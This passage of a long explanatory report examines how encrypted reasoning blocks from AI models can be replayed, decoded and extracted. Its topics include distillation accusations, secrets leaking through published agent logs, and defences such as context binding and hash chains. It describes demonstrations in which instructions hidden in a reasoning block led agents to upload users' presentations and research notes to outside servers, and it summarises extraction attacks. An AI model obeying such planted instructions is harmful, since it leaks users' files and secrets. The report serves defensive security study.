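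OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. It couldn't tell whether all the operators were working together, and it didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. OpenAI may have account records that it has good reason not to publish, but for now the public can't check the attribution.

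Anthropic made a stronger accusation the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also says Moonshot used replay to recover full traces from Claude's encrypted reasoning blocks.

Anthropic alleges that the extraction succeeded, and it accuses Moonshot itself, not just people associated with it. The figure of 300,000 counts relayed requests, so it isn't the number of stolen traces. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot. The accusation is more credible because two companies separately reported the same kind of replay and connected it with the same developer, though this doesn't amount to independent confirmation.

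In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was too early at the time to judge whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. The denial came before both September reports, so it doesn't address their claims about replayed reasoning.

The dates also weaken any simple link between OpenAI's report and Kimi K3. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* gives the model's release date as July 16, more than a week before the peak in requests. Reasoning extracted on July 24 or 25 can't have been used to train a model that was already public. Traces from early July might have been used, but OpenAI describes the activity then as light, and Moonshot would have had about two weeks to use them. Later models could have benefited more. The dates don't affect the separate claim that Moonshot had been collecting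 Claude's output since at least February.

OpenAI's November report described a much larger problem but gave no more evidence of successful extraction. OKDIARIO reports that the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over suspected distillation, and that the pace had risen sharply over the summer. These enforcement numbers show that OpenAI thinks many people are trying, but not how much reasoning anyone obtained.

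### Does Kimi K3 reason like Claude?

A model trained on Claude's hidden reasoning might reason in a similar way. Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of such training by comparing decoded traces from Opus 4.8 with traces from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both of which show their reasoning.

In one published example, researchers began Kimi K3's reasoning with the opening of Opus's decoded reasoning and let Kimi K3 continue. The physics problem involved four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities, where no two photons can occupy the same cavity. Both models then used the same standard technique, which treats the photons as a simpler kind of particle, and noted that closing the chain into a ring complicates it. Kimi K3 also considered whether the formula counted each link between cavities twice, which Opus did not do in the part of its trace shown.

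The visible answers were more alike than the reasoning. Both began with the heading "Setting Up the Problem", followed by nearly the same two sentences. The researchers had supplied only the start of the reasoning, so Kimi K3 generated this wording itself.

The match is striking, but the borrowed opening makes it hard to interpret. The opening included the name of the physical model and the key simplification, which would lead any competent model to the same technique. A fair test needs Kimi K3's answer without the opening and unrelated models' answers with it. GLM-5.2 is a useful second model because a similarity it shares is less likely to come from something peculiar to Moonshot's training. The test also needs many problems, since a search through enough pairs of answers will find a few that look alike.

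Panfilov and colleagues caution that their comparison can't establish distillation. Both models could have learned the same phrases from textbooks and lecture notes. Kimi K3 could also have picked up Claude's style from the many Claude answers posted online, without Moonshot seeking them out. Even if Moonshot did train on Claude, the simplest explanation for the similar openings would be Claude's visible answers, which any customer can read. To connect Kimi K3 to Claude's hidden reasoning, researchers would need to find something it could hardly have learned elsewhere, such as an unusual mistake that Opus repeatedly makes in its traces and corrects before it answers.

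## What can go wrong when encrypted reasoning blocks are shared?

A developer who shares an AI agent's log may share private information they can't see, because the log's encrypted reasoning blocks can contain passwords, customers' details or anything else the model reasoned about. The blocks can also contain an attacker's instruction, which passes to whoever continues the conversation.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant sends a customer the wrong kettle. The developer saves the log, replaces the customer's name and address with placeholders, and posts it online to ask for help. But the model repeated the address in its hidden reasoning while arranging the delivery, so the address is still in the log, inside an encrypted block the developer can't read.

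### Why developers share logs

Logs help other people work out why an agent failed. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe an agent that returns the wrong customer's records. An engineer has to compare the request with the records to diagnose the fault, so both must be shared. Researchers also publish logs so that others can check or continue an experiment. Companies may keep logs for debugging or compliance, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that the reasoning in them can become a lasting store of secrets.

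Careful publishers clean their logs before sharing them. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of logs for studying failures, researchers ran agents only on public test tasks, in a browser with no personal history. They then used software to remove file paths and possible personal details, and checked every log by hand.

Automatic cleaning can miss a lot of identifying information even when the whole log is readable. Xu and colleagues tested it on 240 runs of invented business tasks. After a standard filter had removed patterns such as email addresses, matching software could still pick out the right customer from 32 candidates in 225 runs. In one case, the customer's email address survived encoded inside a notification. The filter also removed evidence that engineers needed. A diagnostic program got the correct output in all 210 faulty runs with the full logs, but in only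 140 with the filtered ones.

Anyone who noticed that encoded email address could have decoded and removed it. But a publisher can't search an encrypted reasoning block for a password or replace a name inside it, so they can only keep or delete the whole block.

### The scan of public logs

Weaker models could decode blocks from strangers' accounts, so Panfilov and colleagues checked what people had already published. They collected 6,708 agent sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks, an average of 47 per session. The collection included sessions from Gemini models, but all the decoded blocks came from GPT models (237,209) or Claude models (78,111).

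The researchers used language models to label the leaks in two passes. First, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed everything that looked sensitive in each decoded trace. This pass was meant to miss as little as possible, so it also picked up placeholders, setting names and other harmless text. It flagged 27,165 blocks, or 8.6% of the total. A second classifier then judged whether the flagged values had the form of real secrets or personal details, such as whether a key followed its issuer's pattern and looked random.

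After both passes, 1,028 of the decoded blocks (0.3%) still contained at least one leak, as did 328 sessions (4.9%). The session figure is more useful for deciding whether to publish a log, because people usually share whole sessions and one leaked password can be enough to cause harm.

Both percentages are rough. The second classifier judged only 6,950 of the flagged blocks, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 20,215. If the researchers left them out, the scan may have missed some leaks. But the classifier had instructions to treat doubtful values as real, and to count a well-formed key even if the conversation said it had expired. Both percentages also appear to include benchmark sessions, in which agents often work with the details of invented people. So the scan doesn't show that 4.9% of sessions exposed a working password or a real person's details.

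### What each total covers

Panfilov and colleagues also counted the distinct items they found. Their totals overlap, so adding them would count some items more than once. The table groups the paper's detailed categories.

| Kind of item | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, absent from visible chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
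| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The paper's most prominent figures, 367 personal items and 182 credentials, cover all sessions, including benchmarks. Together with the technical identifiers, they add up to 912 items, which excludes the "other" category. The total of 704 includes "other" items but excludes benchmark sessions. The 704 include the 64 items that were absent from the visible chat.

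Much of the personal information came from benchmarks, some of which give the agent a complete invented identity. All nine payment cards in the scan came from benchmark sessions. More of the credentials came from genuine sessions, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords. An API key lets a program use an online service, often at the owner's expense, so a stranger who finds a working key can do immediate damage.

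Of the 704 items, 279 are file or repository paths, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. A path can reveal a username or the name of a secret project, but many are harmless. The second classifier had instructions to reject file paths, but also to accept a whole group of values if any one of them was real, which may explain why so many paths remained.

Decoding was also unnecessary for most of these items, since 640 of them appeared in the visible conversation too. The other 64 appeared only in the encrypted blocks, and they include 11 API keys, 3 access tokens and 2 passwords. But the 640 still matter to anyone cleaning a log, because removing every secret from the visible text would have left all 62 API keys in the blocks.

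The leaks can also expose people who didn't publish the logs. One decoded trace listed customers by name, with their hair treatments and the prices they paid. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more sensitive information than public ones, because companies' agents are more likely to handle it. That seems likely, but the scan covered only some public logs and no private ones.

### Why models write private data in their reasoning

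Models often write private details in their reasoning even when developers tell them not to. Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied this in open-weight models in *Leaky Thoughts*. They gave each model an invented user's profile and asked whether it should share a detail in a given situation, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. The instructions told the model to use placeholders instead of real details in its reasoning. Eight reasoning models used placeholders in at most about 5% of traces and real private data in 19% to 78%.

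The researchers then examined 100 traces that contained leaks. They classified about three-quarters of the leaks as simple recollection, in which the model wrote down a single detail, typically the one the question asked about. For example, a model deciding whether to share someone's age would first write down the age. This habit seems to help some models. When the researchers replaced the private details in the reasoning with placeholders before the model answered, the models' scores for sharing appropriate details fell by 8 percentage points on average, while their scores for withholding inappropriate ones rose by only 3.

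Sharing a model's reasoning can also expose private data that its answer leaves out. When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models' answers became about 10 points better at protecting private data, but the models used private data in their reasoning about 12 points more often.

More recent open-weight models have the same problem. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested assistants set up for organisations such as a hospital and a tax office. Each assistant had the records of three invented people and a rule against revealing one person's data to another. Users then tried to get someone else's data with ordinary requests. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal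 data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

These percentages come from tests designed to provoke leaks, so they don't predict how often ordinary sessions would contain one. But one of the smaller models, Olmo 3 7B Think, also repeated protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. A developer therefore can't assume that a block is free of personal data just because the conversation was about something else.

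*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for instructions. Prompts substantially reduced the personal data in the reasoning of the most capable models tested, while weaker models needed extra training. The two studies used different models and tests, so better instructions may help in some cases, but they wouldn't let a developer confirm that a particular encrypted block contained no personal data.

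There is less direct evidence about commercial models. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus, for personal details that were in the prompt. The models revealed the details 52.3% of the time on average, and 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. That reasoning was part of the visible response, so the result shows that writing out steps can expose more data, but it doesn't measure how much the hidden blocks contain.

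Reasoning can also contain sensitive conclusions that nobody typed into the conversation. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), agents combined information from different tools and sometimes wrote a sensitive conclusion in their reasoning without including it in the answer. A search for known names and passwords wouldn't find such a conclusion, even in a log with readable reasoning.

### How a clean-up request can copy secrets

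Asking an agent to remove secrets from a conversation can add new copies of them. Panfilov and colleagues describe this as a recurring cause of leaks, though they don't say how many leaks it caused.

Suppose the developer with the kettle log asks the assistant to remove all the private information from it. The model lists in its hidden reasoning what to remove, including the customer's address and the password for the shop's database. It then replaces these details in the visible text. The developer checks the result, finds nothing private and publishes the log. But the encrypted reasoning blocks from earlier in the conversation haven't changed, and the clean-up has added a new one that contains both the address and the password.

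One real trace in the scan follows this pattern. GPT-5.2 Codex, a coding model, recalled the API keys it had to remove before the user published a project on GitHub. In another session, a user had pasted an API key into a chat with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model wrote out the entire key in its reasoning, followed by a reminder not to repeat it in the reply. The reminder was sensible, but writing out the key put another copy of it in the encrypted block.

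This also fits the results in *Leaky Thoughts*, where asking the model about a private detail often led it to write that detail down. Ordinary search-and-replace software avoids this problem because it doesn't generate reasoning. But the developer has to know which names and passwords to search for, which is probably why they asked the agent for help.

### Instructions hidden in a block

Someone who resumes a stranger's conversation puts that conversation's hidden reasoning into their own model's input. This can affect the model's output even without an attacker. Otroshi Shahreza removed a person's record from everywhere except the model's earlier reasoning, then asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of the 57 conversations where the earlier reasoning had contained a hidden leak. Most of the other models almost never did.

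An attacker could use the same route to deliver a malicious instruction. They can't write one into an encrypted block themselves, but they can get a model to include it in its reasoning, which the provider then encrypts. If the attacker adds the resulting block to a published log, anyone who resumes the log may send the instruction to their own model.

An instruction planted in an encrypted reasoning block is harder for the victim or a filter to detect than one in a readable document, because the visible conversation can look completely normal. The model may also treat the instruction as its own idea, as it did with the hint that Hao and colleagues placed in its reasoning.

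Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated the attack in two settings. In one, they produced a block in which o4-mini had adopted an instruction to copy presentation files to an outside server. They put the block into a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script that would add a slide to a presentation, without mentioning backups or uploads. The script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation. The instruction had passed from an older, smaller model to a newer one.

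The other demonstration was closer to how people might use a published log. The researchers added a block from Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long session from PostTrainBench, a test in which agents carry out AI research. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the session, it kept notes on its research methods in a file and uploaded the file after every change. This could expose weeks of someone's confidential research.

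These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but the paper doesn't give a success rate for either one or compare them with the same instructions in readable text. The attack would be harder to notice than ordinary planted text, but it is unknown whether models are more likely to obey it. The paper cites *Hidden in Thought* (Khalil, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) when discussing customers who move reasoning between their own conversations to get harmful answers, not attacks on other users.

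The victim can't see the instruction but may see its effects. The command to upload the presentation was in the script, where a careful reader could have found it. An agent's uploads would normally appear among its recorded actions too, though someone who leaves an agent running overnight might not check them until the next day. Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers should have stopped the uploads in both demonstrations without anyone needing to read the blocks.

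### What to do with a log

Anyone publishing a log should delete every encrypted reasoning block from it. In an advisory for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues say this is the only way to clean the blocks. The deletion should come last, because asking an agent to clean the log creates new blocks. The publisher also needs to clean the visible text, where most of the secrets in the scan appeared. If the log is in a code repository, earlier versions may still contain the deleted blocks.

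If the blocks are deleted, nobody can resume the run with the model's original reasoning. This is a small loss for most logs, because people can still read the conversation and the agent's actions, and OpenAI reported only a modest benefit from passing earlier reasoning back to the model. Providers have also begun to reject or ignore blocks from other accounts, so a stranger may not be able to use them anyway.

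Sometimes an engineer doesn't need the full log. Xu and colleagues tested an alternative report that showed whether the records belonged to the right customer without identifying the customer. The original diagnostic program worked as well with this report as with the full log, and the matching software identified none of the customers. But someone who already knew how many records each customer had could still identify the right one in 97 of the 240 runs.

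Anyone who has published a log with its encrypted reasoning blocks should assume that others have read the blocks. They should replace every password and key the agent could have seen during the session, including any that don't appear in the visible text, and cancel the old ones. Deleting the log is sensible but not enough, because someone may have copied it, and may have decoded the blocks before the providers made their changes. A new weakness could also expose old blocks unless the provider has retired the keys that protect them. Names and addresses can't be replaced like passwords, so whoever published the log may need to warn the people affected.

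Anyone resuming someone else's log should first remove its encrypted blocks, since they can't be trusted. The model can then continue from the visible text, though it may have to repeat some of its reasoning. Gemini 3 models return an error if a block is missing during tool use, so the user may have to restart from the last finished answer. The visible text could contain planted instructions too, so the agent should have access only to the private files, passwords and outside servers it needs. A log from a trusted colleague carries less risk, but the colleague can't read its blocks either and may have continued it from a stranger's log.

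## Which defences keep hidden reasoning private, and what do they cost?

Context binding stops most replay by rejecting an encrypted reasoning block outside its original context. However, stricter checks make honest customers lose earlier reasoning more often when they switch models or edit a conversation. The provider must also train the model not to copy its hidden reasoning into its output, and check the output in case it does.

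### The proposals and their side effects

Panfilov and colleagues proposed defences when they published their replay attack. The table shows what each defence would stop and how it would affect customers who switch models mid-conversation, branch a conversation to try two continuations, or shorten one to fit the context window.

| Defence | Replay it stops | Effect on switching, branching and shortening |
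|---|---|---|
| Keep traces on the provider's servers | Any replay of blocks, because customers no longer hold them | All can continue if the server allows it |
| Bind blocks to the account | Blocks from other accounts | None |
| Bind blocks to the exact conversation so far | Blocks placed after a different history | Shortening invalidates later blocks, and switching may need a redesign |
| Link blocks in a hash chain | Single blocks moved elsewhere | All can continue, but shortening needs extra checks |
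| Separate the models | Blocks from other models | Switching loses the earlier reasoning |
| Revoke individual blocks | Blocks the provider has identified as misused | Almost none |
| Retire old keys | All blocks made with those keys | Old conversations lose their reasoning |
| Train models to refuse | None, but the model may refuse to copy the reasoning | None |

With server storage, the provider keeps the reasoning and sends the customer a random reference number instead of a block, so a published log contains nothing to decode. Storage alone does not fully prevent replay or extraction, although Panfilov and colleagues say it rules out both. An attacker could replay the number if the provider accepted it from any account, so the server would still have to check who was using it. The model could also still copy out the reasoning once the server had looked it up. Storage also brings back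 the overhead and privacy problems that customer-held blocks avoid.

Binding blocks to the account is the easiest fix, because the provider only has to add the account's identifier to each block's associated data. This stops strangers from decoding the blocks in public logs. It also protects anyone who resumes a log containing an attacker's block, because the provider rejects that block. However, colleagues with separate accounts can no longer pass reasoning to each other, and customers can still decode reasoning from their own accounts.

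Separating the models stops those customers from using a weaker model as a decoder. The strictest form of this defence rejects any block from a different model version, so the earlier reasoning is lost whenever a customer switches versions or the provider reroutes a request. A one-way rule, like the one Anthropic already had for Claude Fable 5, preserves more of that reasoning.

### How the hash chain works

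Panfilov and colleagues designed the hash chain to catch blocks that someone has moved while still letting customers edit their conversations. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the text. The provider puts a fingerprint of the context into each block's associated data, using this formula:

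τₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(τₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

- H is the hash function, and ∥ means joining pieces of text end to end.
- user_id and session_id identify the account and the conversation.
- τₙ is the reasoning in block n, so H(τₙ ∥ salt₂) is a fingerprint of the previous block's reasoning.
- salt₁ and salt₂ are extra values added before hashing. If the provider keeps them secret, a customer can't guess a short trace and check the guess against its fingerprint.
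- τₙ₊₁ is the finished fingerprint, which goes into the associated data of block n + 1.

The researchers use τ for both the reasoning and the fingerprint, which makes the formula ambiguous. If τₙ is just the reasoning in block n, each block depends only on the one before it. If τₙ also includes the previous fingerprint, changing any block alters every later fingerprint. Only this stronger version fits the researchers' warning that removing a block means recalculating all the later fingerprints.

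Suppose customer 17 asks Claude Opus 4.8 to factor three numbers, one after another, in conversation A. The three replies come with reasoning blocks 1, 2 and 3. Block 2 includes a fingerprint made from the account number 17, the conversation label A and the reasoning in block 1. The customer then copies only block 2 into a new conversation, B, with the weaker Haiku 4.5.

The server calculates the expected fingerprint for that position from account number 17, conversation label B and any earlier reasoning (here there is none). The result doesn't match the fingerprint in block 2, so the server rejects the block and Haiku never receives the reasoning. Labelling the new conversation A wouldn't help, because block 1 would still be missing. A stranger who found all three blocks in a published log would fail too, because the stranger's account isn't number 17.

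But customer 17 can return all three blocks in order, in conversation A, and then ask for a transcript. This looks to the server like a customer continuing their own conversation. The design also deliberately lets customers switch to a cheaper model partway through, so customer 17 could send the request to Haiku.

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that the chain still prevents extraction at scale, because the attacker needs a whole conversation instead of a single block. That seems too optimistic for distillation, since a customer who wants training data already has the whole conversation and can limit it to one question and one block. To stop that customer, the provider needs to separate its models or train the weaker one to refuse.

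The formula also leaves out the visible messages, so a customer could change the question above a block without breaking the chain. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers suggest including the exact prompt and the conversation so far. This would catch the change but make ordinary editing harder.

### Branching and shortening a conversation

Branching is fairly simple. Both branches keep the chain as it was when they split, and each continues separately.

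Checking blocks is harder when a developer's software removes some of them to save room. If block 2 is gone, the provider can't use it to check block 3. Panfilov and colleagues therefore allow gaps between blocks, and in most cases the provider would check only that the remaining blocks are in the right order.

They recommend a Merkle tree for this, which combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint covers the whole conversation. The provider keeps only that final fingerprint, or a few that each cover part of the conversation. The software can prove that a surviving block belongs to the conversation by sending it along with the few other fingerprints needed to recalculate the final one, which would be three for a conversation with eight blocks. The provider has to store a little information about each conversation, but far less than the reasoning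 itself.

The researchers also suggest never accepting the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary conversations like the taxi example, where the software returns the first block with both the second and third requests. The provider would need to record which blocks it had accepted and have a way to recognise legitimate repeats.

### Blocks already in circulation

New checks can't protect old blocks, because those blocks don't record which account or conversation they came from. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise providers to retire the old keys and refuse any block made with them. This would stop anyone from using the provider's models to decode the blocks in existing public logs, but customers with paused projects would lose the model's earlier reasoning.

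To soften this, the researchers propose a limited period in which the provider accepts both old and new blocks. Customers could exchange their old blocks after proving that the conversations were theirs. Proving this may be difficult, because the old blocks don't identify their owners, and a provider that promised not to store a customer's conversations may have no other record of who owns them. Attackers could still replay old blocks until the period ended.

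Revocation is more selective. For example, a provider might cancel a block after seeing it in many unrelated conversations. Most customers would never notice, but the provider has to detect the misuse first and can't take back text an attacker has already recovered.

### What the providers changed

OpenAI described its first fixes on September 30, 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company confirmed attacks that used one model to read another's reasoning, and a related weakness in conversation compaction, which condenses a long conversation. It closed a route for recovering the contents of another user's block and strengthened the separation between users, organisations and model families. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI began holding back parts of a response that might expose reasoning while the model was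 still writing the response.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, OpenAI ties these models' reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI trained the new models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, and it uses classifiers to detect attacks in requests and leaked reasoning in responses.

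Such classifiers need to check what a model sends to its tools as well as what it tells the user. EchoCoT, the attack that repeats its request between tool calls, collected the model's reasoning from text the model sent to a tool. Tom's Hardware reports that in September, OpenAI still listed further checks against attacks through tool output as work to do.

These protections make some ordinary software less effective. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the API also drops reasoning after a change of account or a move to a lower model version. In the shopping example, an expensive model could no longer pass its reasoning about the kettles to the cheaper model that arranges the delivery, which would have to work from the visible conversation. Software that cuts early messages to save room would lose reasoning too, and its developer might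 notice only higher bills or slightly worse answers.

Anthropic's documentation describes similar restrictions on passing reasoning to weaker models and between unrelated accounts. Outside evidence suggests that Google has also made a fix. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* left Gemini's hidden traces out of its comparison because replay no longer worked on Gemini models.

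### OpenAI's internal tests

OpenAI tested its new protections with automated attacks. OKDIARIO reports that six different models carried out the attacks and adapted them to the system's responses. According to IT之家, the models had black-box access, which means they could send requests and read responses but couldn't see inside the system. OpenAI combined the results from all six.

The attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request or from the current one. The table shows how often they succeeded.

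| Reasoning targeted | GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If attackers sent 16,000 requests, the number OpenAI saw on two days in July, they would recover about 8,640 traces from the older system and 32 from the newer one at the success rate for earlier requests. At the rate for current requests, they would recover 144 from the newer system. This is only a rough illustration, because an attack in the test may have involved more than one request.

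Context binding probably explains part of the improvement for earlier requests, but it can't help with the current request, because that reasoning is already in the context where it belongs. The improvement for the current request must have come from the model or the classifiers. OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The failure of one attack doesn't show that a model will resist other attempts to extract its current reasoning. EchoCoT hadn't recovered a trace from any GPT model, but OpenAI's own attackers then succeeded 22.9% of the time against the older system, GPT-6 Astra.

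OpenAI ran these tests internally, so it chose the attackers and decided what counted as success. The attacks adapted to the defences, which makes the results more convincing than those of a test with fixed prompts. But in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people found attacks that an automated search had missed. The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is good evidence of a large improvement, but determined people may succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

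### Replay after the August fixes

Panfilov and colleagues couldn't repeat their attacks after reporting them, but replay still worked through at least one other service, Microsoft's Azure cloud, which hadn't yet blocked it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, which Alexander Panfilov co-wrote, reports recovering traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini through Azure.

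The team probably collected the traces around September 2026. Their description of OpenAI's token counts dates from that month, and Google had already fixed the problem. They told Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft about the gap before submitting the paper.

A provider therefore has to protect its models on every service that sells them, not just its own API. At the end of September, OpenAI said its next step was to give models hosted by partners the same protections, according to Tom's Hardware.

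### Can a competitor manage without the traces?

Even if a provider stopped all extraction of its hidden reasoning, a competitor could still train a student model on the provider's summaries and answers. The main finding of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* is that these summaries and answers can be about as useful as the hidden traces if the competitor then continues training the student.

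Researchers usually test a distillation defence by training a student model on the protected material and measuring its performance straight away, but a real competitor would probably go on to use reinforcement learning. In one study, students generally did best with both distillation and reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that distillation gives a student some chance of solving problems it previously couldn't, and reinforcement learning then makes the correct solutions more common.

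To test summaries as a defence, the researchers had a small Llama model, with no special training, expand the summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash into longer reasoning. They then trained a student model with 3 billion parameters on the expanded text. For Claude and GPT, they trained another student on the reasoning traces they had recovered by replay. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two kinds of text performed similarly on difficult maths problems.

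When the small Llama model wrote reasoning without the summaries, training on its text gave the student no advantage over reinforcement learning alone. Expanded summaries didn't fully match full traces. They sometimes led to worse scores on easier problems, and with an open-weight teacher, a small gap opened between the two students after a second round of training.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding that exact traces gave a student model an advantage, because OpenAI tested cybersecurity and didn't expand the summaries. The maths experiments also used small student models, so they don't show how much a frontier developer would lose without the traces.

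### Making the text worse for training

The same researchers tested antidistillation sampling, which changes a model's word choices to make its text less useful for training a student. They applied it to open-weight teachers and trained two students. The table shows average scores on three maths tests before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Text used for distillation | Qwen2.5 0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5 0.5B, after RL | Llama 3.2 3B, before RL | Llama 3.2 3B, after RL |
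|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Ordinary text | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Slightly altered text | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Moderately altered text | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

Reinforcement learning removed the defence's effect on Qwen, a result the researchers emphasise. But ordinary distillation had raised Qwen's final average by only 0.3 percentage points over reinforcement learning alone, so the defence had little to protect. With Llama, ordinary text helped the student, and the altered text left it worse off than no distillation. The researchers suggest that this may simply reflect a worse teacher. Still, the paper's title claims too much about this defence.

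The better argument against antidistillation sampling is that it makes the teacher model less accurate. Even the slight alteration reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 10% of its original level, and the moderate one reduced it by about 30%. Few customers would accept that loss to make the model harder for competitors to copy.

A provider could also leave steps out of its answers, but a researcher who asks for a proof needs those steps as much as a competitor does. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* therefore favours looking for patterns across many requests. Attackers make this difficult by spreading their requests over many accounts, and providers seem to detect most campaigns only afterwards. Sharing warning signs may help, and OpenAI passes its own to other model providers, according to Asianet Newsable.

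Providers can also block a whole subject. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions, and these reportedly stopped one developer from using it to improve a rival model's cyber skills. Blocking a subject prevents some legitimate uses too, but only in that field.

### What encryption can't hide

Encryption can't hide reasoning from the model that has to read it, or control what that model then writes. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning at most "semi-hidden" and warn customers not to rely on the encrypted blocks to protect secrets. OpenAI found the same weakness in the July campaign, whose operators got models to reproduce hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption.

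Unlike an outsider, the provider has the original trace, so ordinary software can compare each response with it before the customer sees anything. A similar check on responses was the only defence that protected the secrets in the 15,000 attacks described earlier. But reasoning is harder to check for than a password, because good answers often repeat parts of it. If a customer asks for a proof and the model works it out in its hidden reasoning, a strict filter might block the answer. A looser filter might miss reasoning that has been paraphrased or translated.

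Information can also leak without any copied text. In Matthew Green's test, the model revealed a secret digit by reasoning for a long or short time, which a filter that compares wording would not have detected.

### Should users see the reasoning?

Providers defend secrecy on safety grounds, arguing that a copied model may have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that represents leading AI developers, describes reasoning traces as a prime target for such copying. The concern is reasonable, but hiding the traces protects less if competitors can rebuild useful reasoning from summaries.

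Traces can also contain harmful information. Panfilov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 think about cars that are easy to steal and then give only advice for manufacturers. The visible answer was harmless, but the decoded trace discussed weaknesses that thieves exploit. The problem was well known, so publishing the trace would probably have done little harm. A trace about weapons or a newly discovered software flaw might do more.

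Hiding the reasoning prevents customers from finding private data or planted instructions in their own conversations. Panfilov and colleagues argue that, commercial concerns aside, showing users the full reasoning seems better for safety. Many more people could then look for problems than just the provider's own researchers.

Interconnects' *The distillation panic* accepts that developers may keep reasoning traces private but objects to treating all distillation as an attack. Many smaller companies and research groups have probably trained on the outputs of commercial models. A rule against bypassing a provider's protections would not affect most of that work, but a broad campaign against distillation might.

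As a compromise, Panfilov and colleagues suggest keeping the newest models' reasoning private and releasing it for older ones, so that more people can study how models reason. An older model's traces should be less useful to a leading competitor, though they could still help a weaker one and might contain harmful information. The provider would also have to stop older models from reading newer models' reasoning blocks. Otherwise, a customer could use an older model's visible reasoning to look for pieces of a newer model's private reasoning.

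Another option is to delete the reasoning after each turn, which modern Qwen models offer as a setting. Customers would have no old blocks to replay or publish by accident, but the model would have to work things out again in later turns. Deletion also goes against the recent trend towards keeping earlier reasoning. It wouldn't let users see the reasoning, or stop an attack like EchoCoT, which copies the reasoning before the turn ends.

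More modestly, Panfilov and colleagues also ask providers to tell customers when personal information enters the hidden reasoning and to explain exactly how they protect it. Such a warning would have helped the developer who published the kettle log.
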